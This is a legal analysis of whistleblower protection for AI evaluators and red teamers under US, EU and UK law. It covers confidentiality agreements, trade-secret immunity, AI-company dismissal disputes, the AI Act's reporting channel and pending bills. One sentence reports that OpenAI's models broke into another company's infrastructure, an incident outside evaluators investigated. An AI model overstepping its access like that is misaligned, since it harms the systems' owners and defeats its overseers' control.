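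Employers have good reasons for confidentiality rules. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is valuable to competitors and would help anyone who wants to misuse the model. The same list is also the best evidence that the safeguards don't work, so an evaluator who wants to prove it has to reveal what the company is entitled to protect.

A non-disparagement agreement restricts criticism as well as information. A former tester may break one by saying publicly that she would not trust her old employer's safety tests, even though she has revealed no secret. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity at stake was about 85 per cent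 of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise unless the agreement bound both sides. The threat may still have kept employees quiet, since they could not have known whether the company would carry it out.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, limits these agreements. It prohibits anyone from impeding a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate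 whether OpenAI's agreements had broken the rule.

A tester at a private developer could therefore tell the SEC that the company was lying to investors about a safety test, whatever her contract said. But the rule does not cover reports to other agencies or newspapers, or dangers unrelated to securities law. The SEC enforces the rule by fining the company, so a tester who has lost her job needs another law to get it back.

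### Trade-secret immunity

Congress created a broader exception in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under section 1833(b) of Title 18, a person is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected legal violation. She may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. If she sues for retaliation, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

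This immunity covers any individual, including freelance red teamers and testers from outside organisations as well as a developer's own staff. The employer must mention it in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that omits this notice cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees under the Act from a person it failed to notify.

The immunity has three gaps for evaluators. An evaluator must suspect that someone has broken the law, so reporting a danger that breaks no law does not qualify. She is immune only from trade-secret claims, so the company can still dismiss her or try to sue her for breach of contract. And the Act does not excuse obtaining material by unauthorised means, such as using a colleague's password to open a restricted folder.

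She may also have to go through part of a lawsuit before a court recognises the immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the trade-secret claim because it was not yet clear what the documents contained or whether the employee planned to use them for anything besides investigating a breach of the law.

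### Copying documents

A tester usually loses access to her results on the day the company dismisses her, so she may want to copy them first. Courts do not give whistleblowers a general right to do this. They tend to look at what the employee took, how she obtained it, why she needed it and who received it.

Charles Matthew Erhart was an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego, so finding problems was his job. He suspected wrongdoing at the bank and reported it to federal regulators. The bank dismissed him in 2015. He sued for retaliation, and within days the bank countersued him over confidential documents he had copied.

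In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), the bank asked the judge to rule before trial that whistleblower laws gave Erhart no defence to its claims against him. The judge refused. She held that those laws could override his confidentiality agreement, depending on the facts, including his reasons for taking the documents. In 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million. The case is somewhat encouraging for evaluators, but Erhart waited about seven years for the verdict and had to defend himself against the bank's claims as well as prove his own.

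Mary Cafasso, who worked for a General Dynamics company, copied almost 11 gigabytes of its files while preparing a False Claims Act suit. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. The court did not decide whether public policy can ever excuse such a breach. It said that anyone relying on that excuse would have to show why they reasonably needed the documents, and that Cafasso had taken far too many to do so.

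Those cases were about whether the company could sue its former employee, not whether it could dismiss her for copying documents. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), a human resources executive in New Jersey copied more than 1,800 pages for her discrimination case. The state's Supreme Court said the company could discipline her for taking the documents, but it protected her lawyer's use of one of them in the case. The court told judges to weigh factors including whether the employee came across a document in her normal work, whether she showed it to anyone besides her lawyer, and whether she broke a clear company policy.

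These factors would help a tester who kept her own report, the logs behind it and her manager's reply, and gave them only to a lawyer. They would count heavily against a tester who copied the whole evaluation database, especially if it contained instructions for making a weapon. A tester may not need to copy anything, because she can tell a government agency exactly which documents exist and where the company keeps them, and let the agency demand them. This is little help if she has reason to fear that someone will delete them first.

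### Why publication has the least protection

The tester who publishes her finding at step 4 loses most of these protections. Trade-secret immunity requires a confidential disclosure to an official or a lawyer, and Rule 21F-17 covers only communications with the SEC. The retaliation laws that might have helped her at earlier steps mostly protect reports to specified recipients, who seldom include the press.

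The Ninth Circuit applied this limit to two auditors in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011). Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann checked the computer controls behind Boeing's financial reporting as part of its compliance with Sarbanes-Oxley. They complained internally that the company was mishandling the audits. They then spoke to a reporter at a Seattle newspaper, although company policy required them to refer press inquiries to the communications department. Boeing dismissed them. The court held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them, because it covers reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, but not to the media.

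Publication also makes the same-action defence easier to prove. Suppose the developer was already angry about the tester's protected reports at steps 1 to 3. If it has dismissed everyone else who published confidential material, it can argue that it would have dismissed her for step 4 alone. Her best reply would be evidence that the developer tolerates leaks of good news, such as an employee boasting online about an unreleased model's test scores.

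An evaluator could reduce the danger to the public by publishing only her conclusion and leaving out the prompts and other technical details. This would make her disclosure easier to defend morally, but her contract probably makes the conclusion confidential too. If the developer sues, she may have to pay damages, and a court may order her to say nothing more.

### What has happened at AI companies

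Several recent disputes involve people who raised concerns about AI and then lost their jobs. Their accounts are allegations, and the employers that have responded deny them.

As head of product safety at Figure AI, a humanoid robot company, Robert Gruendel had a job much like an evaluator's. He sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He alleges that he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that the company dismissed him days after his most direct complaints. He also says it gutted a safety plan he had presented to investors. According to Gruendel, the company told him it was dismissing him because of a change in business direction. Figure later said publicly that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false. If he can prove that the company changed its explanation, a jury may doubt both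 versions, although a company can have two reasons for dismissing someone.

Devin Kim, an engineer in a leadership position at Elon Musk's xAI, says the company fired him for complaining about safety. His lawsuit, filed in California state court in June 2026, alleges that he pressed for safeguards on the chatbot Grok and that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and his supervisor, resisted them. Ba allegedly dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

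Because the law covers illegal conduct, a safety worker like Kim has to connect the danger he reported to a legal violation. Kim's complaint says that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". It mentions areas of law including consumer protection, unfair business practices, and weapons and explosives, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). Killgore's case showed that California protects reports made before a violation is complete, but Killgore objected to a specific omission from a specific document. Kim will have a stronger case if he can identify something equally specific that he told xAI it must not do.

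The Mayo Clinic case is more about research compliance than dangerous AI. A former research director sued in federal court in Minnesota on 6 July 2026. She says Mayo hired her to help align its research with federal standards for governing AI, and that she repeatedly reported problems with patient privacy and with the ethical review of studies on people. She alleges that one study team deleted unfavourable results to hide a 67 per cent error rate.

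*AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints* (Romero, 2026) reports a former employee's account of her dismissal, which includes several explanations that employers commonly give. She says she took her concerns to the legal department in February 2025 and received a $7,000 raise and a thank-you note in March. Weeks later, by her account, Mayo told her to resign or face consequences, called her a poor "cultural fit" and put her on a corrective plan based on events a year old. It then eliminated her job while she was on medical leave, in a layoff that affected nobody else. Romero reports no response from Mayo. If the raise and the note are genuine, they will make it harder for Mayo to argue that her performance was already a serious concern.

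In 2021, Google claimed in *Nature* that its AI could lay out computer chips as well as human experts. Satrajit Chatterjee's team at Google tested the claim and wrote a paper disputing it. Google decided not to publish the paper, and dismissed him in March 2022. He sued in California, alleging that Google had punished him for objecting to what he considered fraud. Google said that the paper did not meet its standards, that it stood by the original research and that it had dismissed him for cause. A court would have trouble deciding who was right about the chips, but it may not have to. An employee's belief can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong, and a company can reject a paper because of its quality rather than its conclusions.

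OpenAI cited confidentiality when it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reported that the allegations partly concerned their work with an outside evaluation organisation, and that all three had been posting publicly about AI safety.

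The three gave their accounts in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into another company's infrastructure. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had needed access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

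OpenAI replied that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside organisation. It said that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it agreed with the recommendations the three had made to its safety leaders. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether Korbak revealed confidential information or merely did his assigned job too frankly.

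Even if he was only being frank, the law might not protect what he said. SB 53 and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protect reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR, an outside evaluator, is neither. An employee assigned to help outside evaluators could therefore lose her job for answering one of their questions honestly. If the answer reveals a danger or a breach of the law, she should also report it to a manager with authority to deal with it. If she were dismissed within 90 days of making a protected report of a breach, California law would also presume retaliation.

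The table shows how far each dispute has tested the legal position of people who report dangers as part of their jobs.

| Dispute | Was reporting part of the job? | Law the employee relies on | Ruling on whether job-duty reports count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruendel v. Figure AI | Yes, he ran product safety | California whistleblower and wrongful-discharge law | None reported |
| Kim v. xAI | Probably in part, since he worked on safeguards | California retaliation and wrongful-discharge law | None reported |
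| Mayo Clinic | Largely, on her account of why Mayo hired her | False Claims Act, with disability and medical-leave claims | None as of 8 July 2026 |
| Chatterjee v. Google | Probably, since the criticism came from his team's research | California whistleblower law | None reported |
| OpenAI dismissals | In part, since Korbak's role included working with METR | None, as no lawsuit has been reported | None |

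Five disputes cannot show how often AI companies retaliate, or how often they have good reason to dismiss someone who has also raised a concern. People who settle quietly, go to private arbitration or decide not to complain rarely appear in the news. The disputes that reach the news are also unusually likely to involve senior staff, who can afford lawyers and attract reporters. A junior red teamer whose contract was not renewed might never learn why.

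The California lawsuits may never produce a ruling on job-duty reports, because section 1102.5 already covers them. The Mayo case is more likely to raise the question. Under the False Claims Act, Mayo could argue that it had no notice of a fraud complaint because reporting compliance problems was the director's job. She could answer that she went to the legal department, though the court may ask whether she did that routinely. She also has to connect the problems to fraud on the government. The Eighth Circuit, whose decisions bind the Minnesota court, has required employees in these cases to prove that retaliation was the employer's only motive, so her claim could fail if Mayo also had a genuine concern about "cultural fit".

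## The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law covers many people whom American statutes leave out, including freelance red teamers and the staff of outside testing organisations. Neither the EU nor Britain has a general rule that denies protection to reports made as part of someone's job. In the EU, however, a report must usually reveal a breach of EU law and go through a recognised channel. In Britain, reporting a danger can be enough, but the employer can still win by persuading a tribunal that it dismissed the evaluator for how she behaved when she reported it.

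### Who and what the Whistleblower Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that every member state must write into its own law. A dismissed tester therefore sues in a national court under that country's law, such as French or Irish law, which may give her more protection than the Directive requires but not less.

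The Directive covers people who learn of a breach in a "work-related context". They include employees, the self-employed, volunteers, job applicants, former staff, and people working for a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A volunteer whom a developer invites to attack a model is probably covered. The recitals, which explain the Directive's purpose, list refusing to use a volunteer again as an example of retaliation. Someone who attacks a public chatbot uninvited has no working relationship with the developer and probably has no claim.

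The Directive also protects organisations that a whistleblower works for. The forms of retaliation it lists include blacklisting and ending a contract for services early, and the recitals add refusing to provide services. If an evaluator reports a breach and the developer then cuts off her organisation's access to its models, the organisation has a much better argument than it would in the United States. But only a human being can be a "reporting person" under the Directive, so a named evaluator should make the report herself rather than have her organisation send it.

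To be protected, an evaluator needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. She does not lose protection if she makes an honest mistake, and her motives are irrelevant. She can report a breach that has not happened yet but very likely will. She can also report conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of an EU rule.

The Directive's main limit is that it covers only reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security. It does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no EU rule. Some countries protect more, such as Ireland, which also covers reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, and France, which covers reports of a threat to the general interest. The Directive required the European Commission to assess by 17 December 2025 how well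 it was working and whether to widen its scope.

### Job-duty reports in the Directive and in Irish law

The Directive's articles do not exclude reports that people make as part of their jobs. They cover information that people acquire through their work "irrespective of the nature of those activities", which seems to include work whose whole purpose is to find breaches. Job duties appear once, in a recital, under which the Directive should protect people whom the law requires to report to an authority, "for instance as part of their job duties and responsibilities". A recital can help a court interpret the articles but cannot add an exception to them, so an employer would have only a weak argument that this one excludes other reports made as part of a job.

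The choice of channel is a bigger problem at step 1 of the four-step example, when the tester files her finding with her manager. To qualify for protection, a person must report through an internal channel that meets the Directive's requirements, report to an authority, or publish under certain conditions. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, run by an impartial person or department that acknowledges each report within seven days and gives feedback within three months. It is unclear whether a tester who enters a result in the evaluation database has used that channel. The Directive defines "internal reporting" as any communication within the organisation, which helps her, but national laws differ. Under German law, protection for an internal report depends on sending it to a designated office. She can avoid the problem by sending the finding to that office as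 well as to her manager.

Ireland, where several AI companies have their European headquarters, does have a job-duty exclusion. Under section 5(5) of its Protected Disclosures Act 2014, a matter does not count as wrongdoing if the worker or her employer has the function of detecting, investigating or prosecuting it, unless it involves the employer's own act or omission. A tester employed by a developer in Dublin can therefore still report her own company's wrongdoing. But the section seems to deny protection to a tester at an outside organisation who finds that a developer is breaking the law, because finding such violations is her job. Willis, the American official who checked whether farms followed their conservation plans, lost for much the same reason.

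The Irish exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Directive, which covers breaches in other organisations that a person deals with through work. But a directive does not directly bind a private employer, so the tester would have to persuade an Irish court to read the section narrowly.

### Going public, proving retaliation and breaking confidentiality

A person can go straight to a public authority. The Directive encourages people to report internally first but does not require it.

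The EU Whistleblower Directive protects publication in some cases, which most American statutes do not. A tester can publish if she has reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can publish at once if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage. She can also do so if she reasonably believes that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, perhaps because someone might destroy the evidence.

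If an employer dismisses an evaluator, she has to show only that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the dismissal was retaliation, and the employer must prove "duly justified grounds" for it. An American employee needs some evidence that her report contributed to the dismissal, even under the most favourable statutes. This difference matters a great deal to evaluators because they report so often that a dismissal soon after a report is weak evidence of retaliation.

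The Directive is inconsistent about what the employer must prove. A recital would require the employer to show that its action was "not linked in any way" to the report. Taken literally, this would stop a company from reprimanding a tester for a bug in her code that inflated a result. The article requires "duly justified grounds", which allows such a reprimand, and it prevails over the recital. A court must still distinguish criticism of the work from punishment for the finding, but the employer bears the risk if it cannot.

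Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a confidentiality agreement cannot stop an evaluator from reporting information that she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal a breach. According to the recitals, she may copy documents she has lawful access to, and she may escape civil liability for reading a colleague's emails. She remains liable for crimes such as hacking, and the protection does not cover material the report does not need. She could probably take the report and logs that show a failed test, but not a whole library of prompts for making weapons. No contract, including an arbitration agreement, can waive or limit these rights. The Directive does not apply to classified information.

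### Which findings breach the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act (Article 87 is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). The article took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, the Directive protected a tester only if she could connect her finding to an area it already covered, such as privacy or product safety.

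Just before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It left Article 87 unchanged but postponed many of the duties whose breach a whistleblower might report. The requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An evaluator who finds today that a recruitment tool would fail the Act's accuracy requirement has no breach of that requirement to report yet, though the result may reveal unlawful discrimination.

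The duties that matter most to evaluators of frontier models have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. They come from Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, developers must evaluate these models, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

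An evaluator could therefore report that her company skipped adversarial testing, or that it released a model without addressing a serious biological risk it had found. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. Few American statutes would cover a warning that a model is easy to steal, but in Europe, if the protection is poor enough, it clearly breaches the Act.

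A failed test does not in itself breach the Act, which requires developers to look for dangerous capabilities. Finding one may show that the company is complying. Missing the company's own safety threshold is not automatically a breach either, but it is good evidence that the company has not mitigated a risk it considers serious. The evaluator should therefore explain what the company is failing to do about the result. Under SB 53 she might have to estimate how many people would die, but she doesn't have to under the Act, because its definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of victims. The definition refers to significant effects on the EU market and to harm that can spread at scale.

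Evaluators do much of their work before a release, which makes timing a problem. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A tester can still report a breach that is very likely to occur, such as her company's imminent release of a dangerous model without safeguards. Her case would be harder if the company had not decided whether to release the model.

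A model can also count as on the market when the developer offers it only as part of its own product. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) makes an exception for some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk. An evaluator can therefore argue that the Act covers a powerful model that the company keeps for its own staff, provided the company uses it in the EU.

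The Omnibus also amended the Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the system is intended for this or lacks reasonable safeguards. A red teamer who finds that an image generator makes realistic nude images of real people on request may therefore have an infringement to report. Testing whether a system will produce child sexual abuse material is itself legally risky. Under a recital, the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check compliance, but only where national criminal law provides a defence.

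### The AI Office's reporting channel

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened a channel for whistleblowers. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites reports from people "professionally connected" to the developers of those models, or to the providers of AI systems that the office supervises. They can write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

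eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office acknowledges a report within seven working days, decides within 14 whether it is competent to handle it, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The Directive treats a report to an EU body like this as equivalent to a report to a national authority. If the office does nothing appropriate in time, the tester may therefore be able to publish.

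The Directive requires authorities to protect any information that could identify the person who made the report, though a developer may still guess who it was if few people ran the test. Volunteers and other outsiders who are unsure whether they count as professionally connected can use a separate complaints tool, which is open to anyone but does not accept anonymous complaints.

### Britain protects reports of danger

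The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblowing rules for England, Wales and Scotland to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Northern Ireland has similar rules. A "qualifying disclosure" must convey information that the worker reasonably believes tends to show one of several kinds of failure, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, and danger to anyone's health or safety. An evaluator can therefore report a dangerous model even if nobody has broken a law.

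Someone's safety must have been endangered, be in danger now, or be "likely" to be endangered. A small chance of a catastrophe can meet this test, because a person can be in danger without being likely to come to harm. For example, a model with a 2 per cent chance of helping someone poison a reservoir endangers people as soon as the company releases it. Developers might argue that such a small chance isn't "likely", and in a 2003 case about legal obligations the Employment Appeal Tribunal read the word as meaning "probable". Even on that reading, only the danger has to be probable, not the harm itself.

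The worker must also reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament added this test in 2013 to exclude private disputes about employment contracts. In *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that the public interest need not be her main motive. A warning about a weapon would easily meet the test. An employer might argue that an evaluator who filed a routine score had no belief about the public interest. This is another reason for her to write down why the result matters.

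The statute has no job-duty exclusion, and it deals with two other arguments that American employers have used. Bringing information to the recipient's attention counts as disclosing it even if the recipient already knows it. The failure also need not be the employer's. A worker at an outside testing organisation who finds a danger in a developer's conduct can report it directly to the developer and still be protected against retaliation by her own employer. Sarbanes-Oxley may not give her that protection.

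"Worker" includes employees, agency staff and many freelancers who do the work personally, but not people who run their own business and treat the developer as a client. It can also include someone whom one organisation supplies to work for another, if she does not set her own terms. An evaluator on placement at a developer could therefore sue the developer, but an independent evaluator may find it hard to argue that she was working "for" the company she was assessing. Volunteers generally have no protection, and neither do testing organisations.

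### Kong v Gulf International Bank

Kong was head of financial audit at the London arm of Gulf International Bank. In October 2018 she circulated a draft audit report warning that a legal agreement the bank used did not protect it adequately against certain risks. The head of legal, who was responsible for the agreement, disagreed and came to Kong's office to argue about it, and Kong questioned her legal awareness. The head of legal was upset, complained that Kong had attacked her professional integrity and told senior colleagues that she could not go on working with Kong. The bank dismissed Kong that December, citing her behaviour towards colleagues.

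The employment tribunal accepted that Kong's audit concerns were protected disclosures, although raising them was her job. It also found that the head of legal had treated her badly because of them, but Kong had brought that claim too late. The tribunal found that the managers who dismissed her did so mainly because they thought her personal criticism of a colleague was unacceptable. Her whistleblowing dismissal claim therefore failed, because British law requires the disclosure to be the sole or principal reason for the dismissal. Kong won a claim for ordinary unfair dismissal.

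Kong appealed, and the whistleblowing charity Protect intervened. The argument against the tribunal's approach is that a large part of an auditor's job is telling colleagues they have made mistakes. Kong could hardly report that the agreement was defective without implying that the lawyer responsible had missed something. If an employer can treat that implication as misconduct, it can punish almost any unwelcome report. Kong and Protect wanted a stricter test, under which an employer could rely on the manner of a disclosure only if the worker had behaved seriously unreasonably.

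In July 2022 the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal. Lady Justice Simler held that separating conduct from disclosure is a step a tribunal may need to take to find out why the employer acted, not a special legal rule. Whistleblowers are not immune from discipline for everything they do while making a disclosure. A manager might object to abusive language, for example, without objecting to the information. But Simler accepted that employers could abuse the distinction. A tribunal should examine the employer's reasons especially closely if the worker's conduct was blameless, or no more unreasonable than is usual when people raise complaints. It must also ask whether the conduct and the disclosure are so closely connected that nobody could sensibly separate them.

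This is a fair statement of the law, since a company must be able to dismiss a tester who screams at colleagues. The result is harder to defend, because Kong's remark was about the mistake she was reporting and does not seem to have gone far beyond ordinary friction between an auditor and the person she audits. But the appeal court could not retry the facts, and it held that the tribunal was entitled to find that the managers were reacting to the remark. A tester who tells the head of product "you don't understand what this model can do" runs the same risk. Her employer can present that sentence as an insult even if it is true and is the point of her report.

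An earlier case, *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), is closer to red teaming. A technology teacher thought his school's new computer system was insecure and broke into it to prove the point. The school gave him a warning, and he resigned. The Court of Appeal held that the law protected his disclosure but not the break-in he carried out to support it. A hired red teamer has permission to attack the system, so she should be safe while she stays within her instructions. If she attacks a server nobody asked her to test, the company can discipline her for the attack even if she finds something alarming there.

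The test is easier to meet if the employer penalizes an employee without dismissing her, such as by demoting her. The disclosure then only has to be a material influence on the decision, meaning more than a trivial one. Since a 2018 Court of Appeal decision, an employee can also use this easier test to sue the individual manager who dismissed her.

Recent reforms help someone like Kong only indirectly. From January 2027, under the Employment Rights Act 2025, most employees will be able to claim ordinary unfair dismissal after six months in a job, down from two years. The Act also removes the cap on compensation for these claims, while whistleblowing claims were never capped. A tester who loses a whistleblowing claim because of her tone could then still recover her full losses if the company dismissed her unfairly. The Act added sexual harassment to the list of failures that whistleblowers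 are protected for reporting, but it did nothing specific for AI.

### The four steps in Paris and London

Suppose the tester works for a large developer and finds that a model due for release fails its published safety threshold and could help a novice attack a water system. The company does not plan to add safeguards. The table compares the Directive's minimum protection with British law.

| Step | EU Directive and AI Act | Britain |
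|---|---|---|
| 1. Files the finding with her manager | Uncertain, because her manager may not be a recognised channel | Yes, if she explains the danger |
| 2. Takes it to senior leadership | Uncertain, but yes if she also uses the internal channel | Yes |
| 3. Reports to a public authority | Yes, including to the AI Office | Yes, if it is a suitable authority and she reasonably believes the claim is substantially true |
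| 4. Publishes | Yes, if the authority fails to act or the danger is imminent | Only if publishing was reasonable in all the circumstances |

In Paris, her report should say that the company is about to release a model without mitigating a systemic risk, because that is the likely breach of Article 55. In London, a report of the danger itself is enough, so British law is better for her at steps 1 and 2 than the US federal statutes or section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, and roughly as good as New York's section 740.

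Step 3 is less certain in Britain, which has no equivalent of the AI Office. The government keeps a list of "prescribed persons", bodies that can receive whistleblowers' reports about particular subjects. The Health and Safety Executive is on it for dangers to the public that arise from people's work. That description could cover an AI developer, though the agency mostly deals with places like factories and building sites. If the tester chooses a body not listed for her subject, she must meet the stricter conditions for disclosures to the wider world.

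Those conditions also apply at step 4. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not act for personal gain. Normally she must also have raised the matter already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence, but a separate rule waives this requirement for "exceptionally serious" failures. In either case a tribunal decides whether the disclosure was reasonable, taking into account whom she told. Telling a specialist journalist who withholds the technical details would be easier to defend than posting the attack publicly. If the disclosure is protected, any agreement that forbade it is void to that extent.

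The two systems differ most on proof. In Paris, once an evaluator shows that she made a qualifying report, the developer must justify dismissing her. In London, she loses her whistleblowing claim if the report was only a secondary reason for her dismissal, although the same evidence could be enough under an American contributing-factor statute. Neither system offers whistleblower awards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

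A tester's legal protection depends more on where she works than on where the developer sells its model. A tester in San Francisco can send her finding to the AI Office because she is professionally connected to the developer. But the Directive protects people through the national laws of EU countries, which probably do not govern her job. SB 53 does not list the AI Office among the recipients of protected reports, so she should also send the report to California's Attorney General.

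## Proposed statutory fixes and what each would change

To protect an evaluator's routine reports, an American statute must cover warnings of danger even when nobody has broken the law and even when giving those warnings is the employee's job. The Whistleblower Protection Act already covers warnings of danger from federal employees, and a Senate bill would remove the extra burden that some of them face because reporting is their job. Other proposals would protect private employees, but none has a clause covering reports made in the ordinary course of their work.

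### S. 4100 and the special rule for federal investigators

Senators Grassley and Wyden introduced S. 4100 in March 2026, less than four months after the Supreme Court refused to hear the case of Farrington, the federal safety inspector who could not prove a retaliatory motive. The bill would amend section 2302(f) of Title 5. Paragraph (1) of that section lists seven facts that do not disqualify an employee from protection. For example, she is still protected if she reported to her supervisor, if she put nothing in writing, or if someone had already disclosed the same information. Paragraph (2) covers employees whose principal job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. When they report something in the normal course of their duties, they must show that the agency acted in reprisal.

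The U.S. Senate's *S. 4100* (2026) makes six edits to this section. Four of them only renumber the list and tidy its punctuation. The other two change the law:

- One strikes out paragraph (2), which deletes the special rule.
- One adds an eighth item to the list, so that an investigator keeps her protection when she reports something in the normal course of her duties.

Congress needs to make both edits. If it only deleted the special rule, an agency could argue that the courts' old job-duty exclusion applied to investigators again. The eighth item would rule out that argument, and the ordinary burdens of proof would then apply. Under those burdens, Farrington would have had to show only that her reports contributed to the Federal Aviation Administration's action against her, and the agency would have had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without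 them.

The burden of proof for a tester at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would no longer depend on whether a dangerous capability is "wrongdoing" or whether finding it is her principal job.

The eighth item has a drafting flaw because it mentions only investigators. A government lawyer could argue that Congress deliberately left out job-duty reports by everyone else, including testers who only measure what models can do. That argument is weak, because the Act covers "any disclosure" and Congress is very unlikely to have meant to protect auditors better than purchasing agents. But the Federal Circuit has read a job-duty exclusion into "any disclosure" once before. The item would be safer if it covered any report an employee makes in the normal course of her duties, without mentioning her job function.

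Supporters have slightly overstated the problem. Government Executive's *New bills would extend whistleblower protections to more feds* (2026) quotes Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project as saying that a recent board decision took ordinary protection away from every employee whose job description lets her act on the problems she finds. He may have meant *Farrington*, but the board marked that order non-precedential, and in *Salazar* it applied the ordinary rule to a man who had reported missing vehicles as part of his job. The better argument for the bill is that an employee cannot tell, before she reports a problem, which rule a judge will apply to her.

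The bill would also make it harder for agencies to supervise people whose main job is to make disclosures. An agency that reprimanded a tester for a bug in her scoring code would have to rely on the same-action defence. S. 4100 goes further than Grassley and Wyden did in their own Supreme Court brief, where they asked only for a motivating-factor test. The Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *Grassley Introduces Bipartisan Legislation Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Duty Bound and Government* describes the bill as replacing "actual retaliation" with the contributing-factor standard that other federal whistleblowers have.

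The bill is labeled a "clarification", which could help employees with pending cases. In *Salazar*, the board applied the 2017 amendment to events from 2013 because that amendment had only clarified the law. The bill would come too late for Farrington, whose case is over.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers

Private employees would gain most from the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers reports on three subjects:

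- a violation of federal law related to AI, or committed while developing, deploying or using it
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI

This bill would protect a tester who reports that a privately owned developer is defrauding its customers. Sarbanes-Oxley normally covers only public companies and their contractors. The bill would also protect a tester who warns that a model is easy to steal, which few American statutes do. However, that protection applies only to systems at or beyond the state of the art, so a tester who finds that last year's model is badly guarded might have to argue that it still qualifies.

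The tester need only reasonably believe that the conduct she reports falls into one of these groups. She can tell her supervisor, or a colleague who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or deal with the problem. Outside the company, she can tell the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or a member or committee of Congress. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a "federal" agency, but this bill omits that word, so a report to California's Attorney General might qualify. The bill does not protect what an employee tells a newspaper or an outside evaluator, so it would not have helped Korbak, the OpenAI researcher who says the company dismissed him over his communications with METR.

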